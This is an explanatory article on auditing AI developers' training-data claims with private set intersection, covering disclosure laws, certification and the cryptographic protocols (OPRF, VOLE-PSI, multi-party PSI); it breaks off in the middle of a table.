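# Private set intersection as an audit of AI training-data sources

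## What a training-data provenance claim says

A large language model learns from a large body of text called its training corpus. A provenance claim is a developer's statement about where that text came from, such as "we trained only on licensed books and approved public datasets." Publishers, authors and regulators have reasons to check these claims but rarely can, because developers seldom let outsiders look at the corpus. Private set intersection (PSI) is a family of cryptographic protocols that lets two parties find the items their lists share without revealing the rest to each other. A multi-party version works for three or more lists, so a developer, a rights-holder and a regulator could in principle compare lists without exchanging them. No regulator or rights-holder has publicly reported such an audit of training data. It remains a design, though the parts needed to build it exist.

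Suppose a publisher has licensed 4,000 of its 13,000 titles to a developer. The developer says it trained on those 4,000 and nothing else from the catalogue, and the publisher would like to check. The quickest way is for one side to hand over its list, but neither wants to. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues describe two general problems with sharing information in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*. The "copy problem" is that whoever receives information can pass it on or misuse it, and no technical limit stops them. The "bundling problem" is that the one fact the recipient needs tends to come attached to others that the sender would rather keep private. Here the publisher wants to know about its own titles but would receive the developer's entire list of sources. Giving both lists to a trusted auditor doesn't solve this, because the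 auditor then knows more than either party and somebody has to oversee the auditor.

### Why each side keeps its list private

Developers mostly cite trade secrets as their reason for not disclosing training data. The fullest statement of this argument is xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), which Elon Musk's AI company filed in January against a California law that requires public summaries of training data. xAI claims secrecy for its datasets' sources, their sizes and its methods of cleaning them. It gives the example of legal text, where every developer may think of using the courts' own websites, but fewer will think of Justia or the Government Publishing Office, and those that do gain an edge. xAI argues that if it named its sources, rivals would immediately acquire the ones they lack. The claim about sizes matters for PSI because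 many protocols reveal how many items each party entered.

This is a litigant's argument, and so far it has not persuaded a court. On 4 March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law. PPC Land (2026) reports that the judge accepted that datasets could hypothetically be trade secrets, but found that xAI had argued in general terms and had never alleged that its own datasets were unique or unusually large. An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had published no decision ten days later, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). In *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, the legal scholar Julius Hattingh (2026) observes that companies find it easier to claim secrecy for "nuts and bolts" details than for general descriptions, because only the details let a competitor copy the work. By that reasoning,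 an itemised list, which a set comparison needs, has a better claim to secrecy than the summary in dispute.

A second reason not to publish a scraped corpus is that it may contain personal data, such as names, photographs and medical details, and publishing it could breach privacy law.

The third reason, which developers are less keen to mention, is legal exposure. In *AI, Copyright and Data Transparency*, Matulionyte counts more than forty legal actions against AI companies in the United States. Stability AI named the public dataset behind its first image models, then disclosed less about its training data with each new version. Matulionyte doubts that a company gains any commercial advantage by hiding its use of a dataset that competitors can already download, and argues that trade-secret law does not protect secrecy that is valuable only for avoiding scrutiny. In *What Training Dataset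 Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) also argues that copyright suits have given developers an incentive to be opaque.

Whether a private audit would help depends on why the developer keeps its training data secret. A developer worried about rivals can accept a protocol that hides everything except the matches. If the worry is being sued, the matches are the dangerous part, so hiding the rest will not make the audit attractive, and the developer would need to be legally required to take part.

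Rights-holders also have confidential information to protect. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, pointed out on Techdirt in June 2026 that a software company can register copyright in proprietary code without showing the code to the public. The US Copyright Office keeps no machine-readable list of works, so the owner's private catalogue may be the only usable list. A publisher's catalogue can also include forthcoming titles, and its licence records show what it sold and to whom. A developer with something to hide could use the full catalogue to decide what to delete before anyone looked.

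A regulator's position is easier. It could simply publish its list of approved sources, unless it had compiled the list from confidential licences.

### The corpus and the declared list

The training corpus, T, is all the data the developer actually trained the model on. The declared list, D, is the data the developer says it used, and it is the set the developer enters in an audit.

D can be too coarse to compare with anything. According to Orr, OpenAI's disclosure under the California law refers to publicly available internet sources, licensed third-party datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers. Nobody can match "publicly available internet sources" against a catalogue of novels. The European Union's template for training-data summaries has a similar gap. For private datasets not publicly known to exist, the fields set out in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary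 of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) include only a general description.

A more detailed record is technically possible. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes training claims that record each dataset's identifier and version, a digest of its contents (a short value computed from the data) and the policy for sampling from it. The developer signs the record and ties it to the exact model file, so that nobody can later attach it to a different model. The signature establishes who made the statement and that it has not changed since, but not that the record lists every dataset used.

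D and T can also differ without any dishonesty. Matulionyte notes that companies repackage datasets into larger collections and lose the annotations, that standards for documenting data are still developing, and that some developers may delete the data once training ends. In federated learning, where an algorithm trains on data that third parties hold, the developer may never possess the data. In such cases, a declared list compiled two years later is partly a reconstruction.

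### Three claims in set notation

Let L be the other party's reference list in the audit. It may be a licensed list (items a rights-holder confirms it has licensed to the developer), an approved list (sources a regulator accepts) or a list of items the developer was supposed to avoid. Let N be a set of specific named items. The sign ⊆ means that every item in the first set is also in the second, ∩ gives the items two sets share, and ∅ is the empty set. "Verifying training data" usually means verifying one of three claims.

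| Claim | In words | In symbols | What must also hold for a check on D to settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | The developer used the named items | N ⊆ T | D ⊆ T (nothing on the list is invented) |
| Containment | Everything the developer used is on the reference list | T ⊆ L | T ⊆ D (nothing is missing from the list) |
| Exclusion | The developer used nothing on the reference list | T ∩ L = ∅ | T ⊆ D (nothing is missing from the list) |

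An author preparing a lawsuit wants evidence of inclusion. A regulator with an approved list cares about containment, and so does a developer that advertises "licensed sources only". A publisher that refused a licence cares about exclusion, and so does anyone asking whether a developer trained on a known library of pirated books. The publisher with 13,000 titles wants the 9,000 it never licensed to be excluded.

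The difficulty is in the last column of the table. An auditor who runs a set comparison sees D but never T. Suppose the developer trained on four sources, T = {a, b, c, d}, but declares only three, D = {a, b, c}. The licensed list is L = {a, b, c, e}. The auditor confirms that D ⊆ L and reports that the developer kept to its licences. The report is wrong because the developer also trained on d, which has no licence, even though the protocol computed the comparison correctly. An exclusion check fails in the same way. If the forbidden list is {d, f}, the auditor finds no overlap with D and misses that T contains d.

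Conversely, a developer can pass an inclusion check for e by adding e to D without training on it. It might do this to satisfy a contract or to make its data look more varied. If D and T are identical, all three results also apply to the corpus. The comparison provides no evidence that they are identical, so every result depends on an assumption that must be verified some other way.

### Hashes, commitments and proofs

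A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always produces the same hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash alone, so two parties can compare hashes instead of files. The ICO, Britain's data-protection regulator, warns in its guidance *Private set intersection (PSI)* that two hashes match only if the underlying records are exactly the same. Even one changed comma breaks the match. Hashes can also reveal which files are in a collection. Anyone who already has a copy of a novel can hash it and look for the result in a list of hashes, so a developer cannot safely just publish a hash of every document.

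A commitment is a short published value that fixes some data without revealing it. It works like a prediction sealed in an envelope and left with a friend until after a match, so that the friend cannot read it early and the forecaster cannot change it. If a developer commits to D before learning anything about L, it cannot later trim D to fit L. This addresses what Bluemke and colleagues call the "edit problem", in which someone alters information before passing it on and the recipient cannot tell. However, the commitment does not show that D was complete to begin with.

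A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Bluemke and colleagues give the example of a barman checking a customer's age on a driver's licence. He has to see the whole card, including height and eye colour, because a date of birth cut out of it would prove nothing. A cryptographic proof could show that the customer holds a valid licence and is old enough to drink, without revealing even the date of birth. In an audit, the developer could prove that every item in the sealed list D appears on an approved list, without revealing D.

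Cryptographers also classify protocols by the kind of cheating they withstand. In a sealed-bid auction, a semi-honest bidder follows every rule but tries to read the other bids through their envelopes, and semi-honest security ensures that the bidder learns nothing this way. A malicious bidder tries to swap envelopes after hearing the other bids, and malicious security protects against that too. Neither kind of security stops someone from bidding money they do not have, since such a bid breaks no rule of the procedure. Similarly, neither stops a developer in an audit from following the protocol correctly with a false D.

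The ICO lists as a practical risk of PSI that some implementations do not check that parties enter genuine data, and some even let a party change its input after the computation has begun. It recommends validating the inputs and having them independently audited. Bluemke and colleagues distinguish "input privacy", which lets others compute on data without reading it, from "input verification", which lets them trust where the data came from. A system may well provide the first without the second.

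### What a verifier may want as output

Even a perfect comparison can return different outputs, the fullest of which is the list of matching items, D ∩ L. Rights-holders in a dispute will usually want this output because, according to *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026), they often need an itemised list of suspect documents to support a claim and direct further checks.

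A count of the matches may be enough. In the ICO's example, one health organisation holds vaccination records and another holds records of medical conditions. They want to know how many people with a condition are unvaccinated, without needing names. Similarly, a publisher may need only a count if its licence fee depends on how many of its titles a developer used. The simplest output is a yes or no to a question such as "is D ⊆ L?", which could be all a regulator needs to grant an approval. If the answer is no, the regulator learns that something is not on the list, but not which item it is.

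A smaller output can reveal as much as a larger one. If the reference list has only one item, a count of one identifies that item as surely as its title would.

### Four approaches to checking

Private set intersection (PSI) is one of four current approaches to training-data provenance. The oldest is disclosure and certification, in which the developer publishes an account of its data or a third party vouches for it. PSI compares lists item by item while keeping them private.

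A proof of training is meant to close the gap between D and T by showing that the model's weights result from training on a committed dataset. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) propose a system in which the developer's software writes every training step into a signed chain of records, and a random sample of the steps can be replayed. They tested it on models of up to about two billion parameters. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that such proofs are hard to produce because training is long and often random, and each step depends on the one before. The proofs also need a trustworthy description of the data; *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) calls verification of training "hollow" without one.

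The remaining approach bypasses the declared list. An investigator can test the finished model for signs that it was trained on a text, a method called membership inference, or can inspect the developer's files. Advanced Television's *OpenAI has to open training data* (2024) reported that OpenAI agreed to an inspection in September 2024, in a case brought by several authors. According to Futurism, the authors' representatives could view the data only in a secure room at the company's San Francisco headquarters, on a computer with no internet connection.

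These approaches differ in how much the check leaks about the corpus to the people who run it. They also differ in whether the developer can leave a source out of what it submits, and whether it can rewrite a source before training so that the version in the corpus no longer matches the original on anyone's list.

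## The case for disclosure and certification

The simplest way to check where training data came from is to look at it. If a developer publishes its corpus, any author can search it without asking permission or trusting a protocol. A developer that cannot publish its corpus can summarize it or show it in confidence to a certifying body. Supporters of these methods can also argue that developers created part of the problem that cryptography is supposed to solve. If a company hides the name of a public dataset only to avoid lawsuits, a legislature can order it to disclose the name, which then no longer needs cryptographic protection.

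Matulionyte, a law professor at Macquarie University in Australia, judges publication, summaries and certification by four criteria. She asks whether each gives rights-holders enough information to license their works or enforce their rights, whether developers can manage it at reasonable cost, and whether it protects trade secrets and privacy. Each option does well with some datasets and badly with others.

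### Publishing the data

Publication works well for data that is already public. A developer that trained on LAION-5B, a free collection of more than five billion captioned images, only needs to name it. EleutherAI, which developed the model GPT-NeoX-20B, links to a copy of its training data. Some collections also have search tools. Artists can search LAION's datasets for their work on the website Have I Been Trained, and *The Atlantic* lets authors search LibGen, a library of pirated books.

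Most datasets have no such tool, so a rights-holder has to pay someone with the skills to search them. The records also lack detail. Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that many developers use, stores each page's address, the time of collection and the raw text, but seldom the author, title or licence. Finding an article there shows that the developer had a copy, but not whether the developer had permission.

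The origin of a copy can decide a lawsuit. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a US judge accepted that training on books was fair use, which needs no permission, but rejected that defence for copies Anthropic had downloaded from pirate sites. Anthropic then settled and set up a $1.5 billion fund for authors, according to *Generative artificial intelligence* (2026), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a bill on training data. Like a public search, a private comparison of titles would not show where each copy came from unless both lists recorded it.

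Full publication faces obstacles besides privacy law. A developer that posted its licensed novels online would be giving them away. Matulionyte also accepts that a carefully curated dataset can have commercial value, which a developer would lose by handing it to competitors.

### Publishing a summary

Legislators have mostly settled for summaries of training data. Article 53(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. According to the Act's preamble, the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". A developer might list its main data collections, such as large databases and archives, and describe its other sources in prose. The European Commission published a template for the summary in July 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has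 been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, August 2026).

California's law, AB 2013, has applied since 1 January 2026 and covers systems released as far back as 2022. Popular AI lists the twelve topics that developers must disclose under the law. Developers must name the sources or owners of their datasets, explain what the data is for, and say what types of data they used and how many data points there are. They must also state whether they bought or licensed the datasets, and whether the data includes personal information or material under copyright, trademark or patent. The remaining topics cover data cleaning, dates of collection and first use, and synthetic data. Developers may give the number of data points as a range, and may estimate it for datasets that keep changing.

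AB 2013 has no penalties of its own. The state would probably enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, under which it could act against a developer that publishes no summary or an inadequate one. This threat is the best argument for mandatory summaries. A developer breaks no law merely by not mentioning a pirated library, but it takes a legal risk if it omits the library from a required statement. How well this deters developers depends on how likely the omission is to be discovered.

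xAI's challenge has not suspended the duty. Besides its trade-secret claim, the company argues that California is forcing it to speak. The state replies that the summaries are factual product information, which it has more freedom to require. At the appeal hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, is deciding only whether xAI should get temporary relief, so even a win for the company would leave the law's constitutionality open.

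Neither law lets a novelist find out whether her novel was used. If a developer states in its summary that a dataset contains 11,000 books from a particular website, an author still cannot tell whether hers is among them, as Matulionyte points out. She needs to know which works the developer took, from where, and when, because websites change their terms of use. A summary is more useful if rights-holders can use it to find the data itself. Microsoft named a public dataset called SlimPajama as a source for its Phi-2 model, so a rights-holder can download it and search it. Somebody also has to verify that the summary is correct and complete. Matulionyte suggests audits paid for by governments or developers, which would add to the cost of disclosure, otherwise the cheapest option.

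Orr thinks more detailed summaries would not produce accountability either. A list of contents doesn't show why a developer chose them. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run their own web crawlers, programs that collect pages automatically, and outsiders do not know how these crawlers find pages or which ones they collect first. The selection can favour older, well-linked, English-language sources from institutions. Orr compares current disclosures to "transparency theater", the legal scholar Evelyn Douek's term for compliance that is mostly performance.

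Much of this is irrelevant to a provenance check, because a publisher that wants to know whether its novels are in the corpus doesn't need the developer's reasons for including them. But Orr also argues that companies build datasets by trial and error, then document the process afterwards as a tidy sequence of steps. If developers write their summaries this way, a summary is weak evidence of what happened, and so is a declared list that the same staff compile from the same records.

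### Answering questions about particular works

California legislators considered going further with Assembly Bill 412. The final text, the California Legislature's *Generative artificial intelligence* (2026), would have let a copyright owner send a developer the registration numbers of its works and ask which ones the developer had used. The developer would have had 30 days to search its datasets and return a list of matches. The search would have had to find "exact or substantially similar copies", using approximate fingerprints where appropriate, and allow for excerpts, cropping and changes of file format. After giving the developer 30 days to correct a violation, the owner could have claimed $1,000 per violation or its actual losses, whichever was greater. Each day of delay would have counted as a new violation.

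This is almost a set intersection, carried out under a statute instead of a cryptographic protocol. The owner would learn which of its works matched and little else about the corpus. But the developer would see the owner's list and run the search itself, so an owner told that nothing matched would have to trust that answer or sue.

The bill also exempted any model trained only on copyrighted works licensed for that purpose. The bill had no procedure for verifying this containment claim, so a developer could have declared its own model exempt.

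The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis gives the main argument in favour. Even under AB 2013, an owner must sue to find out whether a developer used a specific work, and many artists cannot afford to. The Concept Art Association, one of the bill's sponsors, argued that developers would benefit too, because they could reassure owners whose works they had not used.

A coalition of opponents replied that the search was not feasible, that it would expose proprietary information, and that developers would face penalties for honest mistakes. The coalition also warned that anyone who comments on a web page owns a copyright and could sue. The objection about commenters is weak, because the bill covered only works registered, preregistered or indexed with the US Copyright Office, along with some sound recordings from before 1972. The objection that federal copyright law overrides such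 a state law is harder to dismiss. In its analysis, the committee found no direct conflict, since the bill gave owners no new control over their works, but it could not predict how a court would rule on a broader conflict.

The bill did not pass. The California Senate Appropriations Committee held it back on 13 August, according to its *Senate Appropriations Hearing Results* (2026), and the legislative session ended on 31 August. The bill's supporters would have to introduce a new one.

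Other governments have raised the idea of requiring developers to name individual works, but have not adopted it. In the US Congress, the proposed Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act of 2024 would require anyone who creates a training dataset to send the Copyright Office a "sufficiently detailed summary of any copyrighted works" in it. Developers would then at least report to a public body instead of directly to copyright owners, though Matulionyte notes that nobody knows what a "detailed summary" of works would have to contain. A British government consultation in 2024 suggested that developers might have to disclose their use of "specific works and datasets".

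Britain has not yet decided whether to require AI developers to disclose the copyrighted works they train on. *Protect creators' rights*, Edward Phelan's petition to the UK Parliament, asked for a statutory duty to disclose these works in enough detail for creators to identify their own. The government answered on 27 August 2026 that it was reviewing best practice on "input transparency" (openness about training data) and would consider the proposal as part of that work. It did not commit to a duty or set a date. In March it had concluded that creative industries wanted more transparency but disagreed about what developers should provide.

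### Certifying the dataset

Certification lets an expert see a developer's training data while keeping it from the public. Under a proposal by the scholar Han, which Matulionyte examines, the developer would show its data to a designated body, which would assess whether the developer had cleared the rights to use it. The body would owe the developer confidentiality, as the US Food and Drug Administration does to companies whose products it reviews.

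Unlike a comparison of lists, a certifier can open a file labelled "public dataset" and find pirated novels inside, or read a licence and judge whether it covers AI training or only display on a website. For the publisher with 4,000 licensed titles, a certifier could read the contract, look through the files and report in a few weeks, without the two sides having to agree on a protocol. Matulionyte thinks certification could work for datasets like this, where the rights are clear, or for material that copyright plainly does not protect.

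Certification becomes much harder at the scale of a web crawl. A large dataset can contain billions of items, most with no licensing information. The certifier may not know who wrote a text, whether the author is still alive or who owns the rights now. It also has to decide which country's law applies. The EU expects developers who offer models on its market to comply with EU copyright law even if they trained the models elsewhere, so a certificate based on American law may be of little use in Europe. Only a court can settle some questions, such as whether a copyright exception covers a particular use. Rights-holders might therefore not trust the certificate, even after developers have paid for it and passed the cost on to their customers.

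Owners may also learn less from a certificate than they want to know. In countries where authors have strong moral rights, including the right to credit and the right to object to uses that harm their reputation, an author may want to know which models trained on a book even if the publisher licensed it. The author could learn this from a list of matching titles, but not from a statement that the dataset as a whole is lawful.

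The auditing profession that certification requires is beginning to form. In September 2026, California enacted AB 1405 and SB 813, which cover AI auditors and independent verification organisations. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) lists California with Connecticut and Virginia as states that have adopted such a framework, but CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that the governor's office called the standards the nation's first. Certifiers of training data would still need an agreed standard for what counts as cleared. They would also depend on the developer to hand over every file, unless they had the power to inspect its systems.

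### Matulionyte's proposal

Matulionyte proposes what she calls a flexible, accountable and holistic approach, in which the method depends on the dataset. Developers would have a general duty to give rights-holders enough information to exercise their rights, and would choose a method from a code of practice. For a public dataset without personal data, the code might recommend publication. For a confidential one, it might recommend certification, or a summary together with a right to ask about specific works. Developers could also use new methods outside the code if they worked, so private set intersection could qualify.

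The accountable part assigns duties along the supply chain. Whoever creates a dataset would record, as far as reasonably possible, each item's source, owner and licence. The organisation that trains the model would document which datasets it used and how it processed them. The company that sells the model would receive these records and answer to rights-holders. This division makes sense because the seller cannot reconstruct information that nobody recorded when the dataset was made.

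The holistic part would change copyright law. Legislators would first clarify which training uses need permission, then create a practical way for developers to license works in bulk. A developer that made reasonable efforts to clear rights and disclose its data would not have to pay damages for the works it missed, though it might still owe licence fees or have to remove the works from its dataset. These measures address the fear of lawsuits, which cryptography cannot remove. A developer with a licence and limited liability has less reason to hide anything from copyright owners.

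The proposal's weakness is that it depends on legislators settling disputes that are still before the courts, and on an industry with poor records starting to keep good ones. Letting developers choose the method also encourages them to choose the least revealing one. Matulionyte would let rights-holders complain to a regulator or sue if a disclosure gave too little detail. That should work against a vague summary, but rights-holders have no obvious reason to complain about a detailed but inaccurate one.

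### Finding a list to compare against

A regulator might still prefer a private comparison, but it would need a machine-readable reference list. The Copyright Office has no such list, and the gap goes beyond that. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's main objection in *California's AB 412 Still Demands Developers Do The Impossible* (Mullin, 2026) is that the necessary information often does not exist. In the full post, republished by Techdirt, Mullin writes that one image on the web may have a copyright registration, the next a free Creative Commons licence, and the next no protection at all.

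This objection is strong against a universal list but weaker against a check for a single owner. Under AB 412, the owner would have supplied its own registration numbers, so the developer would not have needed a national catalogue. A publisher could likewise enter its own titles in a private comparison, which is enough to test inclusion or exclusion for those titles. A containment test would need a reference list of everything the developer was allowed to use, including unregistered works.

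Even a complete list of registrations could not be matched directly against a developer's training data, because a registration number identifies a work but does not contain its text. AB 412 would not have required owners to send developers a copy suitable for training, so if the work was unpublished software, the developer might have had nothing to search for. Owners and developers would have to agree on an identifier that both could compute.

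Neither the EU's AI Act nor AB 2013 requires a regulator to compile a list of approved training sources, and the nearest substitutes were built for other purposes.

| Possible reference list | What it could help to check | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright Office records | Whether a work is registered | No machine-readable list, and no record of AI licences |
| A publisher's licence records | Inclusion or containment for that publisher's titles | Private, and limited to one owner |
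| Opt-out registries | Exclusion of works whose owners refused | Cover only owners who signed up |
| Catalogues of pirated libraries | Exclusion of known pirated copies | Cover only libraries that someone has catalogued |
| Dataset cards and certificates | Containment at the level of whole datasets | Cards are often wrong, and copyright certification is still mostly a proposal |

Opt-out registries can be large. Spawning, a company that collects opt-out requests, announced in 2023 that it had requests covering 80 million artworks. But an artwork's absence from the registry does not mean its owner agreed to training, so a regulator could not treat everything outside the registry as approved.

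Dataset cards, the standard descriptions that accompany many public datasets, come closer to an approved list. Hugging Face, a popular library of AI datasets, includes these cards and information about whether rights-holders consented. Nineteen corporations, including IBM and Walmart, developed a common standard for recording provenance. According to Matulionyte, however, the documentation is uneven and often incorrect because volunteers and dataset creators supply much of it without consistent checks. The Data Provenance Initiative, which corrects the records of popular text datasets, relies on human labour and is expensive to extend.

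These errors would carry over into an audit. If a card wrongly described a collection of pirated books as licensed and a regulator added the collection to an approved list, a developer that used it would pass the containment check. A regulator would do better to start with a short list of datasets that a certifier had examined, and expand it as the certifier examined more.

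## The case for private set intersection: how the protocol works

Once a regulator or publisher has a reference list, somebody has to compare it with the developer's declared list. Under AB 412, the developer would have run the search and reported the result, while a certifier would have had to see everything. Private set intersection (PSI) avoids both problems. The regulator or publisher computes the exact matches on its own computer, and neither side shows the other its list.

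YouTube and Facebook routinely check uploaded material against lists of copyrighted works using perceptual hashes, which are fingerprints that survive small changes to an image or video. AI companies could do the same before training, but *Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering* (2025) reports little evidence that they do so systematically, and suggests computing costs, incomplete databases and legal doubts as likely reasons. PSI removes the need to hand over a list, but it doesn't solve these other problems.

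Many web browsers use PSI to check whether a user's passwords appear in a list of stolen ones, according to *PICS*, by Goel, Miao and colleagues. In 2021, Apple proposed using a version of PSI to compare users' iCloud photos with known images of child abuse. It dropped the plan after a public controversy, in which many critics objected that Apple could use a different list of images for each user.

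### Why swapping hashes fails

Comparing hashed titles is insecure, although it seems easier than private set intersection. The developer hashes every title on its declared list and sends the hashes to the publisher, who hashes its own titles and looks for matches. Freedman, Hazay and colleagues (2014), in *Efficient Set Intersection with Simulation-Based Security*, describe this as a frequent suggestion and explain the weakness. The publisher can also hash titles it guesses and look for them among the developer's hashes, as it could with any published list of hashes. If there are few enough possible titles, it can try them all and recover the developer's entire list.

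A developer that sends a publisher hashes of its sources in effect reveals the sources, because the identifiers of books and web pages are easy to guess. An ISBN, the number that identifies a book, has thirteen digits, but the first three are always 978 or 979 and the last is calculated from the others. That leaves about two billion possibilities, which an ordinary laptop can hash in less than an hour. Common Crawl publishes the addresses of the pages it collects, so anyone can hash those too.

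The two sides could agree on a secret phrase and add it to each title before hashing. This would stop outsiders from working out the titles from the hashes, but it would not stop the publisher, which needs the phrase to hash its own titles and could use it to hash anyone else's and look for matches. A secure protocol needs a secret that the publisher can use only with the other side's help.

### The first protocols

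Cryptographers developed private set intersection in the 1980s. *Secure and Scalable Circuit-based Protocol for Multi-Party Private Set Intersection* (Su and Chen, 2023) traces the earliest protocols to the Diffie-Hellman method, which lets two people agree on a secret over a public line. *Communication Efficient Multiparty Private Set Intersection from Multi-Point Sequential OPRF* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) credits the first protocol to Meadows.

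In a protocol of this type, the developer turns each of its titles into a number g and raises it to a power a, which is its secret key. The publisher then raises the result to its own secret key, b. For the publisher's titles, the publisher applies b first and the developer then applies a. Since (gᵃ)ᵇ = (gᵇ)ᵃ, a title on both lists ends up as the same number, and the two sides can compare the results. Neither side can test guesses about the other's titles by itself, because it lacks the other's key.

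Freedman and colleagues date the first concrete constructions to 1999 and 2003, and note that their designers analysed them only against parties who follow the rules. The formal starting point was *Efficient Private Matching and Set Intersection* (2004), in which Freedman, Nissim and Pinkas defined the problem and what it means to solve it. A client has a set X, a server has a set Y, and at the end the client learns X ∩ Y. They judge a protocol secure if the client learns no more from it than it would from an imaginary trusted third party who took both sets and gave the client only the matches.

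The protocol encodes the client's list as a polynomial. Suppose the client's titles are numbered 3 and 5. The client forms P(y) = (3 − y)(5 − y) = 15 − 8y + y², which is zero only when y is 3 or 5. The client encrypts the coefficients 15, −8 and 1 and sends them to the server. The encryption is homomorphic, which means the server can do arithmetic on the numbers without decrypting them.

For each of its own titles y, the server picks a random number r and computes an encryption of r·P(y) + y. If y is 5, then P(y) is zero and the client decrypts the number 5, which it recognises from its own list. If y is 7, then P(y) is 8 and the client decrypts 8r + 7. Because r is random, the client learns nothing about the server's title from this number.

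### Labels from a key that one side holds

Many newer two-party protocols use an oblivious pseudorandom function (OPRF). A pseudorandom function combines an item with a secret key to produce a label that looks random to anyone without the key. In the oblivious version, two parties compute the label together. *RFC 9497*, by Davidson, Faz-Hernandez and colleagues, defines them as a server, which supplies the key, and a client, which supplies the item. The client learns the label but nothing about the key, and the server learns neither the item nor the label.

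One way to do this adapts the Diffie-Hellman method. The client turns its title into a number, raises it to a random power and sends the result. The server sees only this random-looking number, raises it to the power of its key and sends the new result back. The client then undoes its random power, which leaves the title's number raised to the server's key.

Freedman and colleagues trace the idea of using an OPRF for set intersection to a paper from 2005. The publisher with 13,000 titles could use one to look for the 9,000 titles that it never licensed:

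1. The developer chooses a secret key.
2. The publisher and the developer run the OPRF on each of the 9,000 titles, which gives the publisher 9,000 labels.
3. The developer uses the same key to label every title on its declared list, then shuffles these labels and sends them to the publisher.
4. The publisher looks for its own labels among the developer's.

A title on both lists has the same label on both. The publisher can't tell which titles the developer's other labels stand for, because it can't make new labels without the key. With plain hashes, the publisher could have tried two billion ISBNs overnight without telling anyone. In this protocol, every guess needs the developer's cooperation, and the two sides agree beforehand how many titles the publisher may enter. The developer doesn't find out which titles the publisher entered or which of them matched.

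### A faster protocol for two lists

The Diffie-Hellman method needs slow calculations for every title. Goel and colleagues build on a faster protocol, VOLE-PSI, which Rindal and Schoppmann published in 2021. VOLE-PSI relies on two tools.

One part of the protocol is vector oblivious linear evaluation (VOLE), which gives the two parties related random numbers before either enters its list. These numbers can be pictured using a set of straight lines on a graph, which all have the same slope, Δ, but cross the vertical axis at different heights, B. The developer knows the lines. The publisher knows one point on each line, with horizontal positions A and vertical positions C, so C = Δ·A + B for every line. The publisher doesn't know the slope, and the developer doesn't know which points the publisher has.

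The other tool is an oblivious key-value store, a way of packing pairs of titles and values into one long row of numbers. Looking up a stored title returns its value, while looking up any other title returns an unrelated number instead of an error message. As long as the stored values look random, nobody can tell from the store which titles are in it. The stores in these protocols are also linear, so if two parties add their stores together, looking up a title in the sum gives the sum of the two separate lookups.

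With the publisher as receiver and the developer as sender, the protocol works as follows:

1. The publisher builds a store P. For each title y on its list, it stores a hash of the title, h(y).
2. The publisher sends A + P to the developer. Because A is random and the developer doesn't know it, the sum reveals nothing about P.
3. The developer multiplies this by Δ and adds B. Since Δ·A + B = C, the result equals Δ·P + C, although the developer knows neither P nor C.
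4. For each title x on its declared list, the developer looks up x in this result and subtracts Δ·h(x). Writing P(x) and C(x) for the values that x would give in P and C, the developer is left with t = Δ·(P(x) − h(x)) + C(x).
5. The developer hashes x and t together and sends the hash to the publisher.
6. For each of its own titles y, the publisher hashes y together with C(y) and looks for the result among the developer's hashes.

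If the publisher has title x, then P(x) = h(x), so the part in brackets is zero and t equals C(x). The publisher can compute C(x), so the hashes match. If the publisher doesn't have the title, P(x) is an unrelated number and t still contains a multiple of Δ.

For example, let Δ = 7, h(x) = 4 and C(x) = 20. If the title is on both lists, P(x) is also 4, so t = 7 × (4 − 4) + 20 = 20. If the publisher doesn't have the title, P(x) might be 9, and then t = 7 × (9 − 4) + 20 = 55. The publisher could guess the title and work out the 4, the 9 and the 20, but it could not compute 55 without knowing Δ. In practice Δ is far too large to guess. The implementation by Goel and colleagues uses numbers of about 252 bits.

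The developer still sends hashes, as in the insecure method, but each hash now includes a number that the publisher knows only for titles it stored beforehand, so the publisher cannot test more titles after the developer has answered. Goel and colleagues add a step in which both sides commit to their lists before they start.

### Adding a regulator and more licensors

An audit may involve more than two parties. Suppose a developer needs permission from both the publisher and the author's literary agency to train on a novel, and a regulator keeps its own list of approved titles. The regulator wants to know which titles on the developer's declared list are also on the other three lists. It could work this out from several two-party comparisons, but it would then also learn which titles the publisher had licensed without the agency's agreement. Multi-party PSI (MPSI) reveals only the titles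 on all four lists.

The 2004 paper by Freedman and colleagues already extended their protocol to more than two parties. Feng and colleagues credit the first working implementation of multi-party private set intersection (MPSI) to Kolesnikov and others in 2017. Two-party protocols improved faster because their designers could start from an oblivious pseudorandom function (OPRF), whereas each multi-party design combined several components in its own way. *Multi-Party Private Set Intersection from Intersection-Gated Oblivious Pseudorandom Function* (Ling, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduced an equivalent function for many parties. It gives the receiver a usable label for an item only if every party has that item. Otherwise, the receiver gets a random label that matches nothing.

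One party acts as the sender and another as the receiver. The remaining parties, called clients, contribute their lists but learn nothing about the result. In the example, the developer is the sender, the regulator is the receiver, and the publisher and agency are the clients.

The protocol first gives each party a public row of random numbers, in which anyone can look up a value for any title. Each party except the regulator then builds a private store. The store returns the same value as that party's public row for titles on the party's list, and an unrelated value for all other titles. The regulator uses its public row unchanged, because it will look up only titles on its own list.

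The parties add the stores together to test whether they all have a title. The table shows invented values for two titles. All four parties have the first, and the agency lacks the second.

| Value for the title | Developer | Publisher | Agency | Regulator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
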